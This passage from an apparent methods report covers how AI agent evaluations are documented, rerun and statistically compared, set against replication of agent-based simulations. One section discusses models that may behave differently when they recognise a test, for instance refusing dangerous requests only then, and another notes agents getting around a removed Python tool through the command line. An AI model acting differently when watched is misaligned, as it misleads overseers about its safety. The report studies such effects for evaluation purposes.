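Missing details can also make it hard for the people who ran an evaluation to explain their own results. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 100 prompts. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%. In more detailed measurements on 23 of the prompts, each completed 26%, and the two sets of records differed on some outcomes. These differences are hard to explain because the records for the main comparison lacked complete information on software versions, model settings and individual attempts. Salman and colleagues recommend linking every result to the run and the grading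 that produced it.

### Published code from an earlier version

Epoch AI has also published code for the benchmark. On its hub, Epoch AI describes its published task definitions as the same as, or extremely close to, the code it ran. But the SWE-bench Verified code that tadamcz posted in *Epoch AI implementation of SWE-Bench* dates from May 2025, nine months before the upgrade, so rebuilding the Opus 4.6 run from it would produce a different evaluation.

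| | Code of May 2025 | Description since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line, and commands from the SWE-agent scaffold for viewing, searching and editing files | A command line, a file editor and a tool that applies changes |
| Budget | 1 million tokens, new and reread together | 2 million new tokens and 20 million reread ones |
| Reminder of the budget | Only when the model stops acting without having submitted | After every turn |
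| Instruction not to change the tests | None | Included |

The new budget allows far longer attempts than the figures suggest. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and that the model rereads everything before it acts. After n turns, it has processed

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1) tokens.

This total reaches the older limit of 1 million tokens after about 31 turns. Under the newer rule, the same model would reach the limit of 20 million reread tokens after about 142 turns, having used fewer than 300,000 of the 2 million new tokens it is allowed. The change affects only attempts that need more than 31 turns, but a replicator who compared only the 1 million and 2 million limits would misjudge the change's effect.

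The older code specifies details that the newer description omits. It ran each task once and stopped any command after 5 minutes and the grading tests after 30. It counted a time-out in grading as a failure, along with any test that should have passed but was missing from the output. In a provenance table, the origin of the 30-minute limit would be "judgement". The programmer described it in a code comment as "hopefully very conservative" and added that they hadn't had time to investigate how long the tests should take.

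The comments also record a gap in the initial state. The code identifies each container only by name, though its author would have liked to store a digest as well, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. Without one, somebody could replace a container under the same name and the code would not detect it. Epoch AI builds the containers in layers that many tasks share, so one error can affect many tasks. In the full SWE-bench, 850 tasks from the web framework Django rely on only 12 versions of the middle layer, and one wrong software package there could affect about 70 of them.

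In February 2025, Epoch AI announced in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* that its internal system already linked every run to the exact revision of the code, and that it planned to make these links public soon. The hub still describes this as a plan. Publishing the links would fill one blank in the record and let readers work out several others.

Even so, the public runs have already been useful to outsiders. METR's maintainers reviewed code from Epoch AI's runs, which let METR study a new question without running the agents again. METR could not have done this with only the average scores.

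### Where evaluations differ from simulations

ODD assumes that a simulation model consists of rules someone wrote down. The harness in an AI evaluation consists of such rules, but the language model inside it does not. Documenting an evaluation therefore requires four fields that ODD doesn't have.

| Difference from a simulation | Extra field | Entry for the Opus 4.6 run |
|---|---|---|
| A remote model can change without notice | Dates of the first and last request, the company serving the model, the identifier it returned, and the answers to a fixed set of check questions | Blank in the written description; the log may give the dates and identifier |
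| Nobody can rebuild the model from a description | How others can get the same model, and until when | Through Anthropic, which keeps the model's weights private; no end date |
| The training data may contain the tasks | When the tasks and solutions became public, when the training data end, and separate scores for older and newer tasks | All tasks and solutions were public by October 2023; no separate scores |
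| The model may behave differently in a test | Signs that could reveal the test, what the evaluators found in the logs, and results from a more realistic version | Blank |

The service behind a hosted model may change soon after the model's release. When Epoch AI tested open models through different hosting companies, the companies served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI points out that new models often come with bugs that companies fix over time. A test in the week of release may therefore give a lower score than the same test a few months later, even though the model's name is the same.

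Check questions would help to detect changes to a hosted model. Before the main run, evaluators could put 200 private questions to the model and save the answers, and a replicator could later repeat them with the same simple program. If the share of correct answers had fallen from 80% to 60%, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop, and the replicator should suspect a change in the service before a problem with the harness. An unchanged share would be weaker evidence that the service had stayed the same, because a company can alter how a model uses tools without affecting its answers to simple questions.

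The second difference is that a language model can't be rebuilt from a written description, which limits what a replication can test. Any programmer can code the rule for a household in Schelling's model from a one-sentence description, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. A replicator can build a new harness but has to use the original model, so every replication of an evaluation is partly a re-run. If two independently written harnesses give the same score, the description of the harness was probably good enough, but the match can't reveal a peculiarity of the model, since both used the same one.

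Once a company withdraws a hosted model, nobody outside the company can repeat the evaluation, however complete the record is. For a model with public weights, the record should include a checksum of the weights file so that replicators can confirm they have the same one.

Contamination, the presence of test tasks in a model's training data, makes a good score weaker evidence, much as calibration does for a simulation's good fit. But a modeller knows which observations were used for calibration, whereas outsiders rarely know what data a company used for training. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models were trained on the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and probably on the bug reports themselves. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, and half of all the tasks date from 2020 or earlier. Epoch AI can delete the later history from each container, but the model may already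 have learned from that history in training.

OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had extra information that helped them pass tests the bug report didn't fully specify. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for this reason. In other benchmarks, an evaluator can expose the problem by separately scoring tasks from before and after the end of the training data. That doesn't work here because the set has had no new tasks since 2023, so the evaluator would need new tasks or private ones.

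Lastly, a language model may behave differently if its instructions reveal that it is being tested, whereas simulated households behave the same way whether or not anyone is studying them. In Epoch AI's 2025 code, the prompt set a hard token limit, and a model that submitted its work received the reply "Your answer has been recorded. No feedback is provided." Employers rarely give instructions or replies like these. The bug reports could also reveal the test if the model memorized the benchmark during training.

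Recognising the test probably matters less for coding scores than for safety scores, since a model trying to fix a bug has little to gain from behaving differently. But if a model refused dangerous requests only when it suspected a test, its score would make it look safer than it is. Evaluators can search the logs for passages in which the model mentions being tested, but finding none doesn't rule out an effect, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. A better check is to run the same tasks without the phrases that reveal the test and compare the results, though this can only show whether those phrases made a difference.

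### Simulations whose agents are language models

Some modellers now use language models as the agents in a simulation. These simulations need both kinds of description, because they are agent-based models that contain AI systems.

Suppose a modeller removes the 50% rule from Schelling's model. Instead, the program tells a language model that it is a blue household, that three of its eight neighbours are blue, and asks whether it wants to move. The grid, the order of moves and the starting positions need the same description as before. Most of the other elements need additions:

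- **Entities:** the language model's version and settings, and whether all households use the same model. If they do, they share its habits, and 2,000 households may be much less varied than 2,000 real families.
- **State variables:** any text that a household carries from one step to the next, such as a memory of earlier moves or a description of its personality.
- **Sensing:** the exact text each household receives. VISA already has a table for what agents can observe, but with a language model the wording matters as well as the facts. "Blue" and "orange" might produce different answers from the names of real ethnic groups.
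- **Submodels:** the prompt, the rule that turns a reply into an action, and what the program does with a reply such as "I'd rather wait and see".

The four extra fields for evaluations apply here too. If the company that hosts the model changes it halfway through a study, the households' preferences may also change.

In a simple case, the modeller can recover written rules by measuring the language model's choices. A household in Schelling's model has between zero and eight neighbours, any number of whom can share its colour, so there are 45 possible situations, or 90 for both colours. The modeller could present each situation to the language model 100 times and publish how often it chose to move. This takes 9,000 requests, while a single run with 2,000 households needs 2,000 requests at every step. If each decision depends only on the current neighbours, a replicator could then rebuild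 the simulation from the table even after the language model is no longer available. The method stops working once households remember the past or talk to each other, because there are then far too many situations to measure.

Validation is harder because Schelling's model is famous, so a language model's training data very likely included descriptions of it. When the language model plays a household on a grid of two colours, separate districts might form because it recognises the exercise and reproduces the known result. The modeller would then have imposed the pattern unintentionally, much like a modeller who uses real marriage rates to decide simulated marriages. Disguising the setting, or comparing the language model's individual choices with data on families who really moved, would be a stricter test than checking whether districts appear.

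Fluent explanations add to the risk because a household that gives sensible reasons for leaving can seem realistic even if real families leave for other reasons. Grimm's guidance requires a reproducible way to determine whether a model matches a pattern, and a reader's impression that the agents sound human is not one.

Language models are also used to replicate simulations. Kazieva had them rebuild agent-based models and found that the quality and structure of the description significantly affected their success. Contamination complicates this use as well, because a language model that saw the original program in training may fill gaps in the description from memory. Its success would then be weaker evidence that the description is complete than the success of a programmer who had never seen the code.

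## Repeating an AI evaluation and judging whether the results agree

Repeating an AI evaluation rarely gives exactly the same score, even with a complete record of the original. If the original score was 62% and the new one is 58%, the cause could be chance, a change in the hosted model, or a mistake in either harness. Working in a fixed order makes it easier to tell these causes apart.

1. Write down the claim to check, the measure, and the largest gap that would still count as agreement.
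2. Fix the versions of the model, harness, tasks and grader, along with every parameter.
3. Reproduce a few tasks exactly, including some that the system originally solved and some that it failed. Give the original answers to the new grader, and compare the text that reaches the model with the text in the original log.
4. Run the whole set several times without changing anything.
5. Compare the results task by task, and read the attempts at tasks where the original and new runs consistently differ.
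6. Change the scaffold, to find out whether the claim holds beyond the original setup.

Step 3 requires few resources and finds many mistakes early. A model's answers vary, but most of the software around it should behave the same way every time. If the grader is a program, it should always give the same answer the same grade, so replicators can require the grades to match exactly, even though they can't expect the final score to. If the grader is a language model, replicators need to run it on the same answers several times to see how much its grades vary.

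The scaffold comes last because replicators who change it too early can't tell its effect from a mistake of their own.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these differences to rounding.

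Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4 and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

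A server that hosts a language model processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches to keep the processor fully occupied. One customer's requests can therefore change the rounding in another's results. An identical batch would give an identical result, but customers can't see or control the batch. According to Thinking Machines, the calculations that produce a model's answer normally aren't affected by the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish, which many engineers blame for the varying results.

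Such small differences matter when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The model then continued from different text, so the differences could grow.

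When the engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This change slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of two modified versions. Only people who run the model themselves can make the change, and even then a different processor or software version may give different numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also affect a model's responses. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can change the line of reasoning and the final answer.

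Identical answers also don't make a score more accurate. If rounding decides whether a model solves a task, fixing the order of additions only makes the evaluator see the same outcome every time. Several runs without a fixed order would show that the model can either solve the task or fail it.

AI agents often solve a task in some attempts but not in others. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two open models, called E and F, ten attempts at each of the 79 hacking exercises in the Intercode benchmark. The temperature was 0.7, so some variation was intended. Model E had mixed results on 49% of the tasks, and Model F on 57%.

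### How much two scores can show

Suppose a system solves 310 of 500 tasks in one run (62%) and 290 in another (58%). If only these totals are available, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 500) = 3.1 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 4-point gap, from about −2 to 10 points. It includes zero, so the totals alone don't show a real difference.

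Now suppose that both sides publish their results for each task:

| | Solved in the second run | Failed in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in the first run** | 270 | 40 |
| **Failed in the first run** | 20 | 170 |

The 440 tasks with the same outcome in both runs contribute nothing to the gap. The whole gap comes from the other 60, and the standard error is now

√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)² / 500) / 500 = 1.5 percentage points.

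This paired interval is about 1 to 7 points, which excludes zero. If chance alone had decided which run solved each of the 60 tasks, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur less than 2% of the time. So the replicator has good reason to look for a cause.

The unpaired calculation gives a wider interval because it treats the two runs as if they had used unrelated tasks. If they had, the outcome of a task in one run would not help predict an outcome in the other, and about 240 outcomes would differ instead of 60. The paired calculation accounts for the fact that the same tasks tend to be easy or hard in both runs.

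Readers can't recover the paired interval from the averages, because the same two averages are compatible with very different tables.

| Solved only in the first run | Solved only in the second run | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.3 to 5.7 points |
| 40 | 20 | 1.0 to 7.0 points |
| 110 | 90 | −1.5 to 9.5 points |

This is a strong argument for publishing item-level results. A list of 500 task names with their outcomes is enough for the calculation, and it takes almost no work to produce because the runner has already stored the outcomes. The replicator can also use the list to look for the cause of a difference. If 25 of the 40 lost tasks ended in a time-out, the new machine may be slower.

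If the original evaluators ran the set more than once, the replicator can also count how many outcomes changed between those runs. If two of the original runs differed on 58 tasks, 60 changes between the original and the replication would be unremarkable, though the replicator would still need to explain why if most of them went in the same direction. With several runs on each side, the replicator calculates the difference between the two sides' success rates on each task, and uses the spread of these 500 differences to calculate the confidence interval.

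Small tests need particular care. Zhang and colleagues compared the four scaffolds in τ-bench on 15 tasks, with one attempt at each. The largest change, 0.267, was a difference of four tasks. Even if the better scaffold had solved four extra tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. The scaffold called "react" did worst with all three models, which makes a real effect more plausible, but its size remains very uncertain.

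### Why "no significant difference" does not show agreement

If the evaluation above had only 50 tasks, and the system solved 31 in one run and 29 in the other, the percentages would be the same as before, but the unpaired 95% interval for the difference would run from −15 to 23 points. The difference would not be significant, yet the second setup could be 20 points worse. Collecting less data therefore makes it easier for replicators to report that they found no significant difference.

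An equivalence test requires evidence of agreement. The replicator first sets a margin, which is the largest gap that wouldn't matter for the claim, and then has to show that the true gap is smaller. The usual method is to calculate a 90% interval and check that all of it lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the test checks each end separately at the 5% level.)

In the example with 500 tasks, the paired 90% interval for the gap runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. The results therefore fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points but pass one with a margin of 7. They can pass even though the gap is statistically significant, because a real gap can still be too small to matter. The replicator has to set the margin before seeing the interval, because otherwise they could choose 7 to get the desired answer.

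The margin within which two results count as agreeing should depend on the claim. If model A reportedly leads model B by 8 points, a margin of 2 points for each score is safe, because A would still lead by 4 if its score were 2 points too high and B's were 2 points too low. An evaluator who claims only that a system can solve more than half the tasks can accept a larger margin when the score is 80% than when it is 53%.

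Stricter margins require more runs. If 60 of 500 outcomes change between two single runs, the runs pass a 3-point margin only if their totals differ by at most two tasks. If those changes are due only to chance and the original and repeat evaluations each average five runs, the averages can differ by up to nine tasks and still pass.

The hacking tests show how "no significant effect" can mislead. Seah and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all their variations and found no significant effect from changing the agent's prompt. On Intercode, however, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one new prompt, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with the other. In a separate analysis, the researchers concluded from such figures that the structured prompts reduced performance. The overall result doesn't rule out such a reduction, and these two gaps would fail any equivalence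 test with a margin below 5 points.

Their test of tools has a similar problem. Overall, removing a model's direct access to Python or to the command line had no significant effect on success. But without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode and Model F used 120 times as many. Both models often got around the restriction by running Python through the command line. Replicators who compared only success rates would have missed a large difference in how the models worked and what the evaluation cost.

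### Joint tests by national institutes

In late 2024, national AI institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each evaluated the open model Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The pilot was meant to compare their methods rather than to learn about the model. The institutes' network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), published the results.

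| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), before debugging | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and logs, read the answers together, and found that the gap arose because their programs extracted the final answer differently and they had set different token limits for the reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

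The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the updated results as aligned, but the UK score was still 1.6 points below the American one. The published margins, ±0.6 for the UK and ±0.5 for the United States, look like standard errors. If so, the unpaired 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 3 points. Whether that counts as agreement depends on how large a difference is acceptable, which the network's account does not specify. Teams that look for mistakes only when their scores disagree also tend to stop once the scores match, even if other mistakes remain. The network suggested registering future experiments in advance, which would help with both problems.

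On SQuAD2.0, the scores differed because the three countries prompted the model differently. This benchmark includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and its score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model gives. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples, and the United States asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its detailed instructions. None of these choices was a bug, and the three scores reflected different amounts of elicitation, so the network recommended reporting the range instead of correcting two of the scores to match the third.

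*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes a second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test.

The third exercise tested agents and included the hacking tests. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia first agreed on a common baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each then varied different settings. Temperature affected only one of the models. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest temperature (0.55) and the highest (1.15), while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that two other settings explain the difference. Top-p and top-k, which stop a model from choosing very unlikely words, were switched on for Model F but not for Model E.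 Someone who replicated the test with the same temperature but without these settings could get quite different results.

The exercise also shows why replicators should test a suspected cause. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a harder set of 40 hacking tasks, so the token limit seemed to explain its low score. But doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed the success rate, because the model mostly used the extra ones to repeat approaches that had already failed.

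In these tests, the institutes deliberately shared most of their setup. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by Singapore and South Korea that was closer to a replication. The two institutes agreed on 12 office and customer-service tasks, the main features of the scaffold and the grading criteria, but each built its own test environment. The tasks tested whether agents would mishandle sensitive information during ordinary work, such as preparing files for a new employee.

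In both environments, a second language model played the human user. In the Korean version, the agent had to call this simulated user as a tool to ask it a question, while in the Singaporean version the scaffold alternated between the agent and the user. Baek and colleagues kept such differences to observe the same problem under different conditions. None of the three agents they tested completed every task both correctly and safely. This conclusion doesn't depend on a single environment, but a difference between the two sets of scores would be hard to trace to one cause.

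Baek and colleagues also dealt with a problem that can make safety scores seem to agree or disagree when they don't. An agent that never sends an email can't leak a password in it, so the graders marked such criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety percentage. Suppose an agent meets nine of ten safety criteria in one environment. In the other, it gets stuck early, so only two criteria apply, and it meets both. Its safety score rises from 90% to 100% because it did less. They therefore tracked how often criteria didn't apply, and anyone comparing safety scores needs that number too.

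### When more tasks do not help

Running more tasks narrows the confidence interval for a particular system. With 2,000 tasks instead of 500, the intervals in the worked example would be half as wide. But many evaluations are used to rank models, and extra tasks can't remove the error that the scaffold adds to a ranking.

Hardy and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with 30,859 attempts from 22 agent benchmarks. They divided the variation in results into parts and calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models. In simplified notation, their formula for one benchmark is

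reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s)).

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance due to some models doing better on particular tasks, and S is the variance due to some models suiting particular scaffolds. R is the remaining variance. The evaluation uses t tasks and s scaffolds. Reliability is 1 if the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and close to 0 if it reflects almost none of them.

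Suppose, for illustration, that M = 1, T = 2, S = 1 and R = 3.3, with 50 tasks and two scaffolds. The reliability is then 0.64. Using infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because T/t and the last term would disappear but S/s wouldn't. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.77.

The results were similar for the real benchmarks. In the nine that Hardy and colleagues analysed most closely, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10. For OnlineMind2Web, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems (models with a fixed scaffold) were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994, than rankings of models alone, at 0.148 to 0.841. Repeating an evaluation with the same scaffold may therefore confirm the ranking of the systems very precisely without showing whether the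 models would keep their order with other scaffolds.

The study does not measure how much results vary from run to run. Few teams had tried the same task more than once with the same model and scaffold, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate luck from cases where a particular model, scaffold and task work well or badly together, and R includes both. Ten attempts per task, as in the joint hacking tests, would make it possible to separate them. In those tests, the uncertainty in the success rate barely fell after about five attempts, because more attempts reduce the uncertainty due to luck but not the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks.

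The scaffold estimates are also uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and many model-scaffold combinations were missing. The limit of 0.10 applies to benchmarks with such narrow coverage. If all scaffolds ranked the models in the same order, adding tasks could help much more.

For a claim about agents' general ability, the budget may be best spent on a variety of benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71, while the full set cost more than $47,000. These are projections from their statistical model. In one test, the model's ranking agreed with four benchmarks it hadn't used better than a simple average of scores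 did, although only 6 to 20 AI models were available for each comparison.

### Repeatable results that are wrong

A faulty task can give the same wrong result every time. In the joint hacking tests, each model failed Intercode's task 7 in all ten attempts. In the logs, an agent tried to download a file but could not find the website. Seah and colleagues could open the file in an ordinary browser, so the test environment was the likely cause. Anyone who repeated the evaluation in the same environment would probably get the same failures and could mistake them for evidence about the models.

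In another task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The other six didn't fail for this reason, so the item-level results alone would have made the task look difficult for the model.

Graders can be consistently wrong too. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaked information, two language models judged whether agents had behaved safely. One disagreed with human graders in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, depending on the language of the task. The judges were usually more lenient than people. Repeating the evaluation with the same judge would reproduce much of this bias, and more runs would make the score more precise without removing the bias.

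Well-known benchmarks have had errors on a larger scale. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models had often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly could score as low as 83.6% if those tests rejected its solutions. The audit doesn't show how common such errors are in the other 362 tasks, because faulty tests are more likely in tasks that models often fail.

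Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version, released in June, that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, however often someone repeats the test. Scores from the two versions shouldn't be compared directly. A replicator who used the new version to check an old score could blame the model or the harness for a gap that came from the corrections.

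Item-level results help evaluators find these errors. Tasks that strong systems fail in every run are worth inspecting, which is roughly how OpenAI chose its 138 tasks. But this method finds only errors that make scores too low. When a test accepts bad solutions, systems pass it consistently, so evaluators also have to inspect a sample of passing solutions, as METR's maintainers did for SWE-bench Verified.

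## Publishing code, tasks and logs, and what to do when they stay private

The national institutes that compared their scores on school mathematics found out why the scores differed because they could read each other's code and logs. Most replicators have access to neither. Agent-based modellers disagree about whether journals should require authors to publish their code. The question is harder for AI evaluations, because the tasks, logs and model are often also private.

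### The dispute over compulsory code

Supporters of compulsory publication argue that a written description is always ambiguous or omits something that matters. Even a perfect description wouldn't explain the published numbers if the original program contained a mistake. *The code is the model* takes this argument furthest by treating the source code as the model itself and the text only as documentation. This removes any mismatch between the model and its specification, but only by definition. A bug then counts as part of the model, while people who have read only the article still believe the model works as the text describes.

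Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, takes the opposite view. Verification is meant to confirm that a program does what the article describes. To check this, a researcher can either read the original code, summarise it in sentences and compare these with the article, or replicate the model from the article alone.

Chanda considers reading the code an unreliable check because people tire and get used to what they have read. They dismiss code that the article doesn't explain as technical detail, and sentences with no counterpart in the code as background. They also tend to interpret ambiguous sentences the way the original programmer did. Someone who rebuilds the model is constantly reminded of any mistake by output that doesn't match, and has to go back to the text. If no reading of the text produces a match, the model fails verification. Chanda adds that researchers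 have little reason to rebuild a model once its code is public, so errors in the code carry over into later work.

Edmonds and Hales's replication supports part of this argument. Without the original code, they traced a discrepancy to the rule for ties and showed that the original claim was too broad. But the same replication contradicts Chanda's other claim, that a faulty model can never pass this kind of test. At three pairings, the rebuilt programs matched the published donation rate even though they broke ties differently.

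The argument also doesn't show that publishing code does harm. Replicators can leave published code unopened until they have finished a first attempt, as Wilensky and Rand advise. Chanda gives no data on whether public code discourages people from rebuilding models, and concedes that such code can help them locate the faulty lines.

### An assumption hidden in the code

In 2002, Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato used an agent-based model to explain why Americans are more likely than Japanese people to trust strangers. They attributed the difference to Americans moving around more. Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, reported that they could not reproduce the results. Macy and Sato (2008), in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, agreed that publishing source code was important and provided theirs.

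*Resolving a Replication That Failed* (Will, 2009) reports an assumption in that code that the article never mentioned. Will thought it was most probably an unintended consequence of how the program was written. When he removed it, the results no longer matched the article. They didn't match the first replication either, mainly because he and Hegselmann had guessed wrong about how the agents learn. For example, they had let newcomers serve as role models.

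The rebuild had therefore failed for at least two reasons, a hidden assumption in the original and wrong guesses in the copy. The failure showed that something was wrong, but the two causes could only be separated with the code, and by then the original article was seven years old.

Macy and Sato (2010), in *The Surprising Success of a Replication That Failed*, accepted the change and lowered the agents' learning rate to compensate. In the adjusted model, mobility could again increase trust, up to a point. The explanation can therefore work without the contested assumption, but this is weaker evidence than the original result would have been, because they chose the new learning rate after the model had failed.

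Code may matter more for complex models. *Leveraging Modularity During Replication of High-Fidelity Models* (Vermeer, Hjorth and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 attempt to rebuild a model of insect pests from the article alone. The rebuilt model met none of the three standards of agreement, and the replicators largely blamed the missing code. Vermeer and colleagues rebuilt a detailed model of HIV prevention whose full code was public, and tested it part by part. One part reached numerical identity and another distributional equivalence. The complete model reached relational alignment, with a correlation of 0.98 between its main results and the original's. The models and teams differed, so the comparison can't prove that the code made the difference.

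People who copy code also copy its errors. Everyone who used the official SWE-bench Verified tests, for example, also used the ones that reject correct solutions. Released code may also not be the code that produced the published numbers, as Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found with the market simulator. Journals still have good reason to require the code, but a replicator should test the paper's description by rebuilding the model from it before reading the code.

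### Eight health-care simulations with public code

Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025), in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, tested how much of a published study an outsider can reproduce from its public code. A discrete-event simulation moves from one event to the next, such as a patient's arrival, treatment and discharge. The team chose eight published studies with code in Python or R and tried to regenerate 63 tables, figures and other results. They allowed up to 40 hours per study, excluding computing time, and repaired or added code where necessary. In this report's terms, these were re-runs with repairs, not replications.

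They recovered 49 of the 63 items, or 78%. Four studies were fully reproducible. Two of these took less than 4 hours each and two took 12 to 15. The other four took 18 to 28 hours each, with 12.5% to 94.1% of their items recovered.

| Obstacle | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| No complete list of software versions | 8 of 8 |
| Code missing for some tables, figures or other reported results | 7 of 8 |
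| No code for the alternative scenarios | 6 of the 7 that had them |
| Code did not calculate some of the outputs | 5 of 8 |
| No open licence at first, so others had no legal right to use the code | 4 of 8 |
| Parameter values in the code differed from those in the article | 4 of 8 |
| No random seed | 3 of 8 |

The researchers ran the scenarios and drew the figures, so they must have had most of the missing material at some point. Sharing it would have taken little extra work.

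Heather and colleagues also scored each article against reporting checklists and found no relationship between the scores and success. On a checklist for this type of simulation, the study with one of eight items recovered met 78% of the criteria, while a study with all ten items recovered met 68%. A few entries, such as complete parameter values, still mattered a great deal.

The 78% is a rough guide because it comes from only eight studies, chosen for variety. The team judged by eye whether results were close enough, and it had to use current versions of R because it couldn't restore the old ones. Studies with public code are also unusual. Heather and colleagues cite a review of 564 health-care simulation papers in which only 8.3% shared their code. They also cite a study of infectious disease modelling articles in which only 21% to 23% were fully reproducible with very little troubleshooting.

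### Archives, badges and how often modellers use them

CoMSES Net, a network of modellers, runs a public archive for simulation code, the *Computational Model Library*, which listed 1,355 models in late November 2026. Authors upload their code with a written description and can ask for a peer review, which *Computational Model Library Peer Review* describes as a simple checklist for code and documentation. Models that pass receive a badge and a DOI, a permanent identifier that articles can cite. Publishing a release locks its files, so any change requires a new release. Will used the library to store the Macy and Sato model with and without the disputed assumption, under the title *Replicating the Macy & Sato Model*.

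The *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* marks some articles with an Open Code badge, and CoMSES Net's *Open Science = Open Code* sets out the conditions. Authors must place the code in a trusted public archive, link to the exact version they used, document it, and list the other software it needs with version numbers. A personal website or the code-sharing site GitHub does not qualify. The owner of a GitHub project can delete it, and a link to the project alone doesn't identify the version that produced the results. A promise to send the code by email does not qualify either. According to Heather and colleagues, when researchers wrote to modellers who had made this promise, fewer than 1% responded.

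The badge shows that the code is archived, not that it produces the published numbers. Mustafee, Monks and colleagues explain in the *Journal of Simulation* that the journal has offered to check this since December 2025. Its review teams run the submitted model and award a separate badge if they can reproduce the results. They also accept models built with commercial software if they can get a licence for it.

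Most modellers still don't publish their code. Janssen (2017), in *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models*, found public code for about 10% of 2,367 articles from 1990 to 2014. Janssen, Pritchard and Lee (2020), in *On code sharing and model documentation of published individual and agent-based models*, extended the survey to 7,500 articles and found public code for 11.2% of them, and for 18% of those from 2018. Only 3.1% of all the articles had code in a permanent archive. Code was public for 45.6% of the articles in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, which recommends sharing it, but for none of the 183 in *Physica A*.

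Even when policy questions were urgent, most studies did not share their code. Von Hoene, Von Hoene and colleagues (2025), in *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?*, reviewed 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19 and found that 41% shared code. Their figure is not directly comparable with the 3.1%, because they counted GitHub as a permanent repository. Studies that claimed policy relevance were less likely to share code than the others. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* used automated text searches on 1,338 articles and found that less than a quarter shared code.

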